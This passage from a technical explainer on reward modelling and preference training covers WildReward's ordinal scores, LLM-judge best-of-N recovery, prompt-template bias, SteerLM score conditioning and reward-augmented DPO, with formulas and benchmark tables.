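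They trained the reward model by ordinal regression on single responses, so no pairs were involved. It estimates the probability that the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is the expected grade:

$$r = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)$$

If the probabilities are 95, 80 and 30 percent, the score is 3.05.

Peng and colleagues tested whether scores were comparable between prompts, using 948 responses from different conversations. They measured how often a response that got a positive reaction scored higher than one that got a negative reaction, regardless of prompt. WildReward did significantly better than reward models trained on pairs. But the test labels were produced by the same method as the training labels, which gave WildReward an advantage.

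Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested WildReward themselves and found its score levels no better than those of other reward models. The responses selected from HelpSteer using its scores had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six main models, and centering lowered that average by 0.17 points.

The differences between WildReward's scores for responses to the same prompt were well calibrated. After rescaling, its calibration error was 2.8 percent, compared with 8.8 percent for ArmoRM. Llama-3.1-8B also did better after DPO with WildReward, averaging 62.6 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 60.4 percent with ArmoRM. Each DPO pair consisted of the best and worst of eight responses to the same prompt, so this result doesn't show whether scores can be compared between prompts.

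Users' reactions can also set a response's score at the wrong level, since people often complain when a model correctly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such labels. With the correction, the smaller version of WildReward scored an appropriate refusal higher in 90.4 percent of test pairs, up from 28.5 percent. But its accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful response was the right choice, fell from 97.0 to 72.0 percent.

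### A good correlation but poor choices

A correlation between scores across the whole pool can be a poor guide to how well they identify the best response to one prompt, and pairwise accuracy is a poor guide to filtering. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale of 0 to 100, then compared its scores with reference scores released with the responses.

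GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses. The correlation fell to 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81 percent in the reference scores, which means much of the agreement was about which prompts had good responses overall.

Landesberg measured the value of the judge's choices by recovery:

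$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's choice} - \text{quality of random choice}}{\text{quality of best response} - \text{quality of random choice}}$$

If randomly chosen responses have an average quality of 0.6 and the best response has a quality of 0.8, a judge whose choices average 0.7 has a recovery of 50 percent. GPT-5's recovery was 21 percent. It used only about 20 different scores and gave two responses to the same prompt the same score about two-thirds of the time.

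In a test with 7,000 pairs, comparing responses directly reduced ties from 59.8 to 3.9 percent and raised recovery from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. But in a stricter test with four responses per prompt and a limited token budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately.

Landesberg repeated the scoring test with five other judges on 500 prompts, and the correlation was lower within prompts than overall for all five. GPT-5.2 did best, with a correlation of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and a recovery of 69.4 percent. Llama-3.3-70B had a correlation of 0.31 overall and 0.23 within prompts, and a recovery of 18.6 percent. Fitting the judges' scores to the reference scores with isotonic regression raised the overall correlation by about 23 percent on average but had almost no effect on recovery.

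The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, so the exact percentages depend on how accurately those scores measure it. The difference between the two correlations still shows why a developer needs to test a scorer on the decision it will be used for.

### When an offset changes the ranking

A reward model takes the prompt and response together as input, so it may learn a bonus for a typical feature of the responses instead of a constant offset for the prompt. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this prompt-template bias in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

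Suppose all the training responses to requests for a technical article are technical articles, and all those to requests for an advertisement are advertisements. A reward model could score every technical article 5 points higher without affecting any training comparison. If a language model then answered a request for an advertisement with a technical article, that response would wrongly get the extra 5 points.

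Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on writing tasks in 20 formats. In one example, the prompt asked for a healthy-eating slogan, and the reward model scored a technical article (−3.01) above an actual advertisement (−3.15). Reinforcement learning on such scores could teach a language model to write technical articles whatever the user asked for.

To reduce the bias, they added a second output to the reward model at the last token of the prompt. This output, *C*(*x*), estimates the average score of responses to the prompt, and training adds a penalty for the difference between it and each response's score:

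$$\text{penalty} = \big(r(x,y) - C(x)\big)^2$$

They then subtract *C*(*x*) from the score before reinforcement learning. The new reward model correctly ranked the technical article (−5.76) below the advertisement (−4.19). Subtracting *C*(*x*) can't change the order, because it is the same for every response to a prompt, so the penalty must have changed what the reward model learned.

The results were mixed. The new reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 89.7 to 74.0 percent, while its accuracy on reasoning rose from 52.2 to 55.4 percent. A Llama-2-7B model trained with it scored higher on DROP, a reading test, than one trained with the ordinary reward model (31.6 versus 29.5), but lower on MT-Bench (2.98 versus 3.09 out of 10). A version that also corrected for length scored the same on DROP, 31.6, and higher on MT-Bench, 3.67.

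### Good responses to easy prompts

A filter with accurate levels will tend to keep responses to easy prompts, because easy prompts have more good responses. On IFEval, all six candidates passed the check for 218 of the 541 prompts, which gives 1,308 passing responses, more than the 974 the filter keeps. A filter could therefore select only correct responses without distinguishing correct from incorrect responses to the same prompt. The resulting dataset would have a perfect pass rate, but a language model might learn little from it that it couldn't already do.

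Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a preliminary test of whether better selection produces a better language model. They filtered a set of training pairs once by raw scores and once by centered scores, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each selection with DPO. Only 30 percent of the combined data appeared in both selections. Yet both trained models won 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with the original model, and neither of two LLM judges preferred one trained model to the other.

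The test was too weak to rule out a difference. Neither selection clearly improved the original model, and the judges were unreliable. Even the more consistent judge gave the same verdict on at most 27 percent of prompts when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses. DPO also learns only from comparisons within a prompt, so the levels affected which pairs the model trained on but not how much it learned from each.

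## SteerLM: ratings as instructions to the model

Filtering uses scores to choose which responses a model trains on. Score conditioning keeps low-scoring responses in the training data and includes each response's score in the model's input. The model learns what responses with each score look like, so the developer can later request a high-scoring response by putting a high score in the prompt.

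NVIDIA used this method to train SteerLM, two chat models with 13 and 43 billion parameters. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented the method in *SteerLM* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning.

### From predicting ratings to requesting them

The training has four steps:

1. Train a model to rate responses. NVIDIA started with Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. It kept seven attributes, including quality, helpfulness, humor and toxicity, and converted the ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9. A language model learned to read a prompt and a response and write out the seven ratings.
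2. Use this model to label more data. It rated about 349,000 conversations from HH-RLHF, which have no ratings of their own. It also rated the Open Assistant conversations again, and its ratings replaced the volunteers'.
3. Fine-tune a second model to write each response, given the prompt and the ratings.
4. Ask the second model for responses with a quality of 9, rate them with the first model, and fine-tune the second model again. The labels in this round are the ratings the responses received, which may be lower than 9.

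In step 3, a training example for the correct moon explanation would look like this:

> Why does the moon look bigger near the horizon? quality:9,toxicity:0,humor:0,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:9,not_appropriate:0 The moon's width in the sky hardly changes. The difference in size is an illusion.

Special markers separate the question, the label and the response. Only the response counts towards the loss, so the model doesn't learn to write the question or the label. The incorrect explanation could appear in another example with the same question and a label beginning "quality:2". The rating model in step 1 trains on nearly the same text, but with the label after the response.

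To get a good response, NVIDIA set quality and helpfulness to 9 and the other attributes to 0.

### Results in 2023

Dong and colleagues compared SteerLM with ChatGPT 3.5 and other chat models of the time on 80 prompts. GPT-4 graded the responses from 1 to 10, and the larger SteerLM model's total score was 104.2 percent of ChatGPT 3.5's. Twelve volunteers also ranked responses, and their rankings implied a 59 percent chance that SteerLM would beat ChatGPT 3.5, although the confidence intervals overlapped. SteerLM's responses averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT 3.5, so length bias may have helped SteerLM.

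These models are long out of date, but the tests of each part of the method are still informative.

| Change, added in order | Points relative to ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|
| Open Assistant conversations without ratings | 79.7% |
| Add the volunteers' ratings as labels | 96.2% |
| Train on only the 3,400 samples with the highest quality rating | 98.1% |
| Use predicted ratings instead of the volunteers' | 102.7% |
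| Add HH-RLHF and a small set of questions about the model's identity | 103.7% |
| Train again on the model's own responses | 104.2% |

Adding the labels made by far the largest difference. Predicted ratings worked better than the human ratings they were learned from, probably because the prediction model evened out differences between strict and lenient volunteers. With 80 prompts, the last two gains are too small to mean much.

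SteerLM still made factual errors and was weak at tasks such as summarising and rewriting a text. NVIDIA therefore collected the first HelpSteer dataset (Wang, Dong et al., 2023). It has 37,120 responses to about 10,000 prompts, many of which include a long reference text. NVIDIA's 43-billion-parameter model wrote four responses to each prompt, and about 200 people in the United States rated them from 0 to 4. Unlike HelpSteer2's annotators, they did not compare two responses.

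| Attribute | Average rating | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.79 | 1 |
| Correctness | 2.84 | 0.85 |
| Coherence | 3.30 | 0.63 |
| Complexity | 1.44 | 0.24 |
| Verbosity | 1.53 | 0.26 |

NVIDIA then trained Llama 2 70B with labels for these five attributes and four from Open Assistant. The model scored 7.54 on MT-Bench. The same base model scored 6.29 after fine-tuning on Open Assistant without labels, 6.98 after DPO on Open Assistant, and 7.21 after reinforcement learning on HH-RLHF, which took five times as much compute.

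Only the SteerLM model used HelpSteer's ratings, so this comparison doesn't show that conditioning is the better method. Without the five HelpSteer attributes in its labels, the SteerLM model scored 6.90, slightly less than the DPO model.

### Where the idea came from

Reinforcement learning normally trains a network to choose actions that earn a high reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed making the reward an input instead. As *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, the network receives a situation and the reward that followed, and learns to predict which action led to that reward. To get the best action, the user enters the maximum reward.

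*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied this to whole sequences of actions with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. The label is the return, the total reward still to come. On Atari games and simulated robots, the method matched or beat the leading methods for learning from recorded data.

The next year, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) used reward labels in *Quark* to make GPT-2 less toxic. They had the model continue many prompts, scored the results, sorted them by score into five equal groups and marked each group with its own token. They trained the model on all five groups, with a penalty for drifting from the original, then prompted it with the top group's token to generate new text and repeated the process. The chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 52.0 to 3.5 percent, compared with 4.4 percent for PPO, a standard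 reinforcement learning algorithm. Because the labels are relative, the top token stands for less and less toxic text as the model improves.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues added labels from the start of pretraining, when a model first learns language. They put a "good" or "bad" token before every sentence, depending on whether its toxicity score passed a threshold, then gave the model the "good" token when generating text. This reduced the average toxicity score of a small model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Using the tokens from the start worked better than adding them halfway through training. Google later used such tokens in part of the pretraining data for its PaLM 2 model.

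A label can also record which model wrote a response, rather than a score. *OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) trained a model on about 6,000 conversations with GPT-4 and 64,000 with the weaker GPT-3.5, labelling each conversation with the model that wrote its responses. When the trained model was used, its prompt included the GPT-4 label. This method assumes that GPT-4's responses are better on average, and it gives a poor GPT-4 response the same label as an excellent one.

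Directional preference alignment (DPA) uses a trade-off between attributes as the label. In an example from *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024), a user who wants less verbose responses enters the direction (0.8, −0.6), which gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and verbosity a weight of −0.6. A response that scores 8 for helpfulness and 5 for verbosity is then worth 0.8 × 8 − 0.6 × 5 = 3.4, and one that scores 9 and 8 is worth 2.4. The user only has to choose the weights and doesn't need to know which scores are achievable.

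| Method | Label | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | Total future reward | Any number |
| Quark | Group in a ranking by score | 5 in the toxicity test |
| Pretraining with good and bad tokens | Whether a sentence passes a threshold | 2 |
| OpenChat | Model that wrote the conversation | 2 |
| SteerLM | Ratings of seven attributes | 10 for each attribute |
| DPA | Weights on attributes | Any direction |

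Finer labels let a user request responses from a smaller, higher-rated group. If quality follows a normal distribution, the top half of responses averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, the top fifth 1.4, and the top hundredth 2.7. But each finer group has fewer examples, and noise in the scores reduces the benefit. If the noise has the same variance as quality, the three averages fall to 0.6, 1.0 and 1.9. Lu and colleagues found that using more groups made Quark's text less toxic but slightly less fluent.

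### What the model learns from a label

Let *D*(*y* | *x*) be the share of response *y* among the training responses to prompt *x*, and let *P*(*a* | *x*, *y*) be the chance that this response gets label *a*. With enough data and a large enough network, a model that trains on the labels learns the distribution given by Bayes' rule:

$$P(y \mid x, a) = \frac{D(y \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, y)}{P(a \mid x)}$$

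The denominator is the overall chance of label *a* for the prompt and makes the probabilities add up to 1. So asking for a label reweights the original responses by their chance of getting that label.

Suppose 10 percent of the responses to a prompt are good, and the top label goes to 90 percent of the good responses and 10 percent of the others. Out of 100 responses, 9 good ones and 9 others get the top label, so asking for that label raises the share of good responses from 10 percent to only 50 percent.

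The result depends heavily on how often an ordinary response gets the top label by mistake and on how many responses were good to begin with.

| Good responses in the data | Good after asking, if 10% of the others get the top label | Good after asking, if 1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 48% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

Giving the top label to the remaining good responses matters much less. If all good responses got it, instead of 90 percent of them, the share in the example would rise only from 50 to 53 percent.

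Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty also reweights the original distribution, but by e<sup>r/β</sup>, as in the derivation of DPO. Conditioning gives the same result as using log *P*(*a* | *x*, *y*) as the reward with β = 1. In the example, conditioning multiplies the odds of a good response by 9. Because β is fixed at 1, a developer who wants a stronger effect needs a more selective or more accurate label.

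The formula also shows the effect of prompt offsets in the scores. If a scorer gives nearly every poem a 9, asking for a 9 barely changes which poem the model writes, because all poems have about the same chance of getting that label. If the same scorer never gives an explanation of the moon more than a 6, the data contain no 9s for that prompt, and the model must extrapolate from 9s on other prompts.

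### Should poor responses stay in the data?

A developer could instead train only on responses with the top label. With unlimited data, the resulting model would produce the same distribution of responses as a model trained on all the labels and asked for the top one, so the poor responses can help only when data are limited. A model can still learn grammar and relevant vocabulary from an incorrect explanation of the moon, and it may learn what makes a response good by seeing what the bad ones have in common.

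In Quark, training on the top group alone cut the chance of toxic text further, from 3.5 to 1.4 percent, but the text became much less fluent and more repetitive. The share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the small top group.

Wang and colleagues tested OpenChat against several simpler ways of using the same data. The figures are win rates on three chat tests, the first against an older OpenAI model and the other two against GPT-3.5.

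| Training | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Vicuna benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 89.5% | 57.5% | 85.0% |
| Without source labels | 79.1% | 38.1% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on all conversations | 78.6% | 33.1% | 46.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-4 conversations only | 85.8% | 33.4% | 84.4% |

The full method also gave GPT-3.5 conversations a tenth of the weight of GPT-4 conversations, but the labels mattered more than the weights. Its advantage over training on GPT-4 conversations alone was mostly on MT-Bench. On the Vicuna benchmark, keeping the 64,000 GPT-3.5 conversations made almost no difference.

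The pretraining experiments also give some support to keeping low-scoring text. Filtering it out reduced unwanted text about as well as labels did, but on two of the three tasks it damaged the model's general abilities more than any other method. Code was a partial exception, because on one test of writing working programs, Korbak and colleagues found that only filtering matched ordinary pretraining.

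In SteerLM's own results, however, the best 3,400 samples worked slightly better than the full dataset when both had the volunteers' ratings. This may be because the ratings were noisy, since a wrong label on a poor response does more harm when there are many poor responses.

### Lucky labels

A high score can be due to luck, and conditioning on scores doesn't separate luck from quality. Suppose one action scores 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, while another always scores 5. Every recorded 10 came from the first action, so a model conditioned on a score of 10 will take that action and average 1 point, less than the 5 it would get if conditioned on a score of 5.

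In the same way, a response can get a high rating by luck if a lenient rater graded it. Training on predicted ratings, as SteerLM does, reduces this problem because the predictor has no information about who graded each response. But it doesn't remove biases that the raters share, so if they favour long responses, asking the model for a 9 will produce longer ones.

### Conflicting and impossible requests

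The labels can conflict with one another or with the prompt. When a user wrote "Tell me a joke" with humor set to 6 or lower, SteerLM replied that it didn't know any jokes, and NVIDIA's default was 0. With humor at 9, its answer to a question about a good way to spend a day was "By spending it with you, of course!", which is funny but unhelpful.

Some combinations of ratings are rare in the data. In HelpSteer, helpfulness and correctness are so strongly correlated that few responses can have a 4 for one and a 0 for the other, so a model has few examples from which to learn that combination. In step 4 of SteerLM's training, NVIDIA avoided this problem by requesting only combinations that appeared in the training data. When it tested the HelpSteer model, however, it set complexity and verbosity to 4, far above their averages of about 1.5.

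A request can also specify a score higher than any in the data. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users of Decision Transformers generally ask for more than the theoretical maximum return to encourage better actions. Bayes' rule is undefined for such a request because it divides by the label's probability, which is zero. The network still produces an output by extrapolating. Extrapolation may work when the network has learned to treat the label as a number on a scale, but it seems less likely to work with a label such as "quality:12", which is text the model has never seen.

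### Does the model do what the label asks?

Even ordinary requests may have little effect. Dong and colleagues gave SteerLM 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses and raised the toxicity setting from 0 to 9. The average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.063 to 0.104. In the HelpSteer model, raising the verbosity setting increased the average response length from 422 to 1,125 characters, but raising the complexity setting increased the reading level only from grade 8.5 to grade 9.1.

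Wang and colleagues point out in the HelpSteer2 paper that SteerLM's training doesn't check whether responses match the requested ratings. SteerLM 2.0 adds a stage that does. The trained model writes several responses to a prompt, and a reward model estimates how likely each one is to get the requested ratings. Further training then moves the model towards the distribution of responses that Bayes' rule gives for those ratings.

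Conditioning alone also doesn't limit how far a model drifts from its starting point, which is why Quark includes a penalty. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM drifted far from the original model and produced text with very high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns it low probability. The model trained with DPO stayed much closer to the original. This may not apply to NVIDIA's version of SteerLM, which was trained on different data. The HelpSteer model's responses had the lowest perplexity of the six models NVIDIA compared.

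### Tests in 2026

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal for return conditioning in reinforcement learning as a family of strategies, one for each requested return, so that asking for a medium return should produce medium results. SteerLM's toxicity settings fell well short of this ideal.

In November, *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the good and bad tokens to 844 labels for language models. The labels describe a passage's content and style, and come from features that an analysis tool found inside another language model. During pretraining, the model learned to predict each passage from the preceding text and a list of features that the passage had or lacked.

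The researchers chose so many labels because a developer has to fix them before pretraining and can't add one later without starting again. They also gave the labels a separate input that the text can't alter, whereas in SteerLM the label is part of the same text as the user's message, which can interfere with it. Their three-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, was much more resistant to hostile prompts than Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model of similar size, and responded about as strongly to steering. It was trained on less than 5 percent as much text. But the experiment tested control over content and style, so it doesn't show whether asking for a high quality score produces better answers.

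Score conditioning doesn't appear to have become a standard way to train chat models. NVIDIA itself now uses its HelpSteer data to train reward models for reinforcement learning, as with Nemotron 3 Nano. Other researchers have combined score labels with preference pairs, so training also makes the worse response less likely.

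## Reward-augmented DPO: asking for a response of score 10

SteerLM trains on single responses labelled with scores, and DPO trains on pairs of responses without scores. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) combine the two in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*. They add a score to the prompt of each DPO pair, then ask the trained model for a response with a score of 10.

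### What DPO does with a 9 and an 8

Suppose two correct explanations of the moon illusion score 9 and 8 out of 10. In a DPO pair, the 9 is the chosen response and the 8 is the rejected one. As in the derivation of DPO, let *q* be the trained model's probability of a response divided by its probability before training. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma(u), \qquad u = \beta \log q_{\text{chosen}} - \beta \log q_{\text{rejected}}$$

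and it keeps falling as *u* grows. With enough training, the 8 becomes extremely unlikely compared with the 9, even though it is nearly as good. Zhang and colleagues call this unlearning.

In the other example, three responses score 9, 1 and 0, and the dataset pairs both the 9 and the 1 with the 0. DPO favours the 9 and the 1 over the 0, but no pair compares the 9 with the 1. A model that gives the 9 and the 1 equally often therefore fits this data as well as one that always gives the 9.

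The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) had already described unlearning. When NVIDIA trained a chat model with DPO, the probabilities of both responses in a pair fell, even if the chosen one was good. The loss allows this because it depends only on the relative size of the two ratios, so the lost probability can go to responses outside the dataset.

Zhang and colleagues checked for unlearning in Qwen2-7B-Instruct, using rejected responses from UltraFeedback's test set that scored 5 or higher. DPO made these responses much less likely, while their own method made them only slightly less likely.

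### One pair becomes two

For a requested score *g*, Zhang and colleagues define the goal-conditioned reward

$$R(x,y,g) = -(g - r(x,y))^2$$

where *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score the response actually received. The reward is highest, at 0, when the response has exactly the requested score. If *g* is 9, the explanation that scored 9 gets a reward of 0 and the one that scored 8 gets −1. If *g* is 8, the rewards are the other way round. Each original pair therefore becomes two:

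| Score in the prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The one that scored 9 | The one that scored 8 |
| 8 | The one that scored 8 | The one that scored 9 |

The system prompt, which comes before the user's message, contains an instruction to respond "while implicitly achieving the following target score", an explanation that scores run from 1 to 10, and a final line with the target score, such as "Overall score: 9". After training, the final line is always "Overall score: 10".

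A model that ignores the score can't learn anything from the two new pairs. Its *u*, taken in the original order, would be the same for both pairs, so their combined loss would be −log σ(*u*) − log σ(−*u*). This is lowest at *u* = 0, where the model's preference between the responses is unchanged from before training. The loss can fall further only if the model responds differently to "9" and "8".

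The squared difference decides which response wins, but DPO doesn't use its size. Responses scored 9 and 2 become two pairs in the same way as responses scored 9 and 8, with only the prompt text differing.

An 8 in the prompt can favour either response in a pair, because the response that scored 8 may be the better or the worse of the two. A 10 always favours the higher-scoring response, except in ties, because no response can score above 10.

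### Length-controlled win rates

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's response with its own and estimates the probability that the tested model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 50 percent means that GPT-4 Turbo judged the two models equally good on average.

Longer responses tend to win. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, correct for this by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

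$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma(\text{model term} + \text{length term} + \text{instruction term})$$

The length term depends on the difference in length between the two responses and levels off when the difference is large. The instruction term accounts for how hard each instruction is. Dubois and colleagues fit the regression, set the length term to 0, and average the resulting probabilities. This average is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its responses were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's.

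Suppose the length term for one response is 0.6 and the other two terms add up to −0.4. The predicted chance of winning is σ(0.2), or 55 percent. Without the length term, it is σ(−0.4), or 40 percent.

The length correction makes it harder to win by writing more. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own normal responses ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent without the correction and from 41.9 to 51.6 percent with it. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

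The regression can separate length from quality only if a model writes some short and some long responses. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. The correction can therefore be inaccurate for a model whose responses all have a similar length.

### Results with UltraFeedback

Zhang and colleagues trained five models on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's scores from 1 to 10 as labels. One of the five, SPPO, was a Gemma model already trained on UltraFeedback with another preference method.

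| Model | Length-controlled win rate before training | After DPO | After reward-augmented DPO | Average length after DPO and after reward-augmented DPO, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.7% | 18.8% | 26.0% | 1,643 and 2,270 |
| Qwen2-7B | 20.9% | 21.5% | 31.2% | 1,797 and 1,789 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.8% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 2,053 and 2,006 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 49.2% | 50.7% | 59.3% | 1,464 and 1,872 |
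| SPPO | 55.6% | 52.8% | 61.0% | 1,544 and 2,543 |

With 805 instructions, these win rates have standard errors of less than 2 points, so most of the gains are too large to be due to chance. Qwen's result is the most convincing because its responses didn't get longer. SPPO's responses became 65 percent longer, so its result depends heavily on the length correction.

Plain DPO was a weak baseline in these experiments, since it hardly improved Qwen or Gemma. On Arena-Hard, another test with an LLM judge, it lowered Gemma's score from 42.8 to 35.8. One likely reason is that UltraFeedback's responses came from models available in 2023, many of them weaker than the models Zhang and colleagues were training.

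Relabelling doubles the number of pairs, and the extra pairs alone might have improved the results. To check this, Zhang and colleagues relabelled the pairs for only half of the prompts and left out the rest, which gave as many pairs as the original dataset. Qwen still reached 29.6 percent, not far below the 31.2 percent with all the prompts. Gemma reached 53.1 percent, which is better than plain DPO but well below the 59.3 percent with all the prompts.

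Another experiment compared the method with SteerLM, starting from an early version of Zephyr. The ordinary win rate was 8.2 percent for SteerLM, 8.6 percent for DPO and 13.4 percent for reward-augmented DPO. Combining labels and pairs did better than using either alone, although it also produced the longest responses.

The gains were much smaller on six academic tests, such as school mathematics and science questions, where each question has a known answer.

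| Model | Average before training | After DPO | After reward-augmented DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49.21% | 50.34% | 50.05% |
| Qwen2-7B | 53.65% | 53.74% | 54.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.78% | 53.50% | 54.37% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.02% | 59.22% | 59.75% |
| SPPO | 57.77% | 58.77% | 59.55% |

Mistral did slightly worse with the new method than with plain DPO. Llama's advantage came entirely from TruthfulQA, where its score rose from 56.6 to 63.3 percent, and its average on the other five tests fell slightly. The original version of UltraFeedback contains TruthfulQA's questions, so this gain would mean little if the training data included them.

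The difference between the two kinds of test matters because GPT-4 produced the training labels and a later version of GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval. A model trained to produce responses that GPT-4 would rate a 10 should do well when GPT-4 is the judge, whether or not people would agree. Length control removes only one of the biases that the two versions of GPT-4 could share. Zhang and colleagues didn't have people judge the models' responses, so it isn't clear how much of Qwen's 10-point gain users would notice.

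### How much does asking for a 10 help?

Zhang and colleagues varied the score in Qwen's prompt after training. They also asked the plain DPO model for a response of score 10, although its training had not included scores.

| Model and request | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-augmented, asked for 10 | 31.2% | 27.6% |
| Reward-augmented, asked for 8 | 28.7% | 25.6% |
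| Reward-augmented, asked for 6 | 25.6% | 18.9% |
| Plain DPO, asked for 10 | 24.4% | 20.8% |
| Plain DPO, no score requested | 21.5% | 19.4% |

The model gives better responses when asked for higher scores, but the prompt alone accounts for about 3 of the 10 points gained over plain DPO. Even when asked for a 6, the reward-augmented model had a higher length-controlled win rate than plain DPO, though not a higher ordinary win rate. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a general effect of the training. For instance, the reversed pairs may keep the model from drifting as far as it does with DPO.

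This also complicates the argument about unlearning. Training still pushes the model away from the response that scored 8 when the prompt asks for a 9. The model keeps that response for prompts that ask for an 8, but a developer who always asks for a 10 never uses those prompts. Keeping the response can help only if the model uses what it learned from it when asked for a higher score.

There is a little evidence that it does. When Zhang and colleagues removed the reversed pairs in which the rejected response had a high score, Qwen's win rate fell from 31.2 to 29.4 percent. When they removed the pairs in which the rejected response had a low score, the win rate was 31.8 percent. We would expect this pattern if good rejected responses are useful, but the differences are small enough to be chance.

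### Weak scorers, strong scorers and DPO's own scores

Another experiment used different scorers: the reward models PairRM, which has only 0.4 billion parameters, and ArmoRM, which is much larger. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five responses to each of about 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and one of the reward models picked the best and worst to form a pair. In a simpler version of the method, Zhang and colleagues added the chosen response's score to each prompt but didn't create the reversed pair.

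| Length-controlled win rate | PairRM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 41.8% | 42.3% |
| Chosen response's score only | 44.7% | 48.7% |
| Both scores, with reversed pairs | 48.2% | Not reported |

The model started at 22.9 percent, so plain DPO worked much better on the model's own responses than it had on UltraFeedback's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reversed pairs are necessary with a weak scorer, which more often rejects a good response, and that the chosen response's score is enough with a strong scorer. Without the missing result, we can't tell whether reversed pairs would also have helped with ArmoRM. But the 6.4-point gain was achieved without reversed pairs, so it can't come from preserving rejected responses. It fits better with the other complaint, that DPO treats good and mediocre chosen responses alike.

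They also tried requesting five of ArmoRM's attributes, including honesty and helpfulness, instead of one overall score. This raised the win rate to 56.6 percent.

The method can work without a separate scorer. After ordinary DPO, each response has an implicit reward, β log *q*, as in the derivation of DPO. If training doubled the probability of one response and halved that of another, their implicit rewards with β = 0.01 would be 0.007 and −0.007. Zhang and colleagues used such rewards to relabel UltraFeedback, then trained the original Qwen model again. The resulting model's length-controlled win rate was 32.6 percent, compared with 31.2 percent using GPT-4's scores. On Arena-Hard, it scored slightly lower, 28.3 compared with 30.1. A developer could therefore use the method on a dataset that records only which response won.

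### Does a 10 have to mean the same thing for every prompt?

The implicit reward leaves out β log *Z*(*x*), the term in DPO's reward formula that depends only on the prompt, so rewards for different prompts can be offset by arbitrary amounts. The implicit reward still worked about as well as GPT-4's scores, which suggests that the method can tolerate such offsets.

This is partly because each pair contains two responses to the same prompt. Suppose a scorer gives poems scores from 8 to 10 and explanations of the moon scores from 4 to 6. The model can still learn from every pair to give the better response when asked for the higher score. A score of 6 would go to the better explanation of the moon but might go to a terrible poem, and the model can learn this difference because it sees the prompt as well as the score. It would do more harm if the scorer's range shifted unpredictably between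 similar prompts, because a middling score would then give little indication of which response to prefer.

Offsets do matter when the developer asks for a 10, because if no explanation of the moon scored that high, the model has to extrapolate, as with SteerLM. Zhang and colleagues argue that their models can extrapolate to scores that are rare in the data. But GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback go up to 10, so the models probably saw requests for a 10 during training. Removing every response that scored 10 from the training data and then asking for a 10 would have tested extrapolation properly.

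Ties cause little trouble. If both responses scored 8, the two new pairs have the same score in the prompt but opposite winners, so the loss is lowest when the model keeps its original preference between the responses. Plain DPO would instead push the model towards whichever response the dataset happened to list as chosen.

Errors in the scores are more serious. If the scorer gives a good response a 4 and a worse one an 8, the model learns to prefer the worse one when asked for an 8. It learns to prefer the good one only when asked for a 4, which no developer will request. The bug that Argilla found in UltraFeedback could be especially harmful because it gave scores of 10 to responses with very negative critiques. Any of these left in the training data would teach the model to respond badly when asked for a 10, the score requested in use.

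### What the theorem assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with *N* relabelled pairs, the gap in reward between their trained model and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. Both models are asked for the top score. The proof depends on several assumptions that don't match the experiments well:

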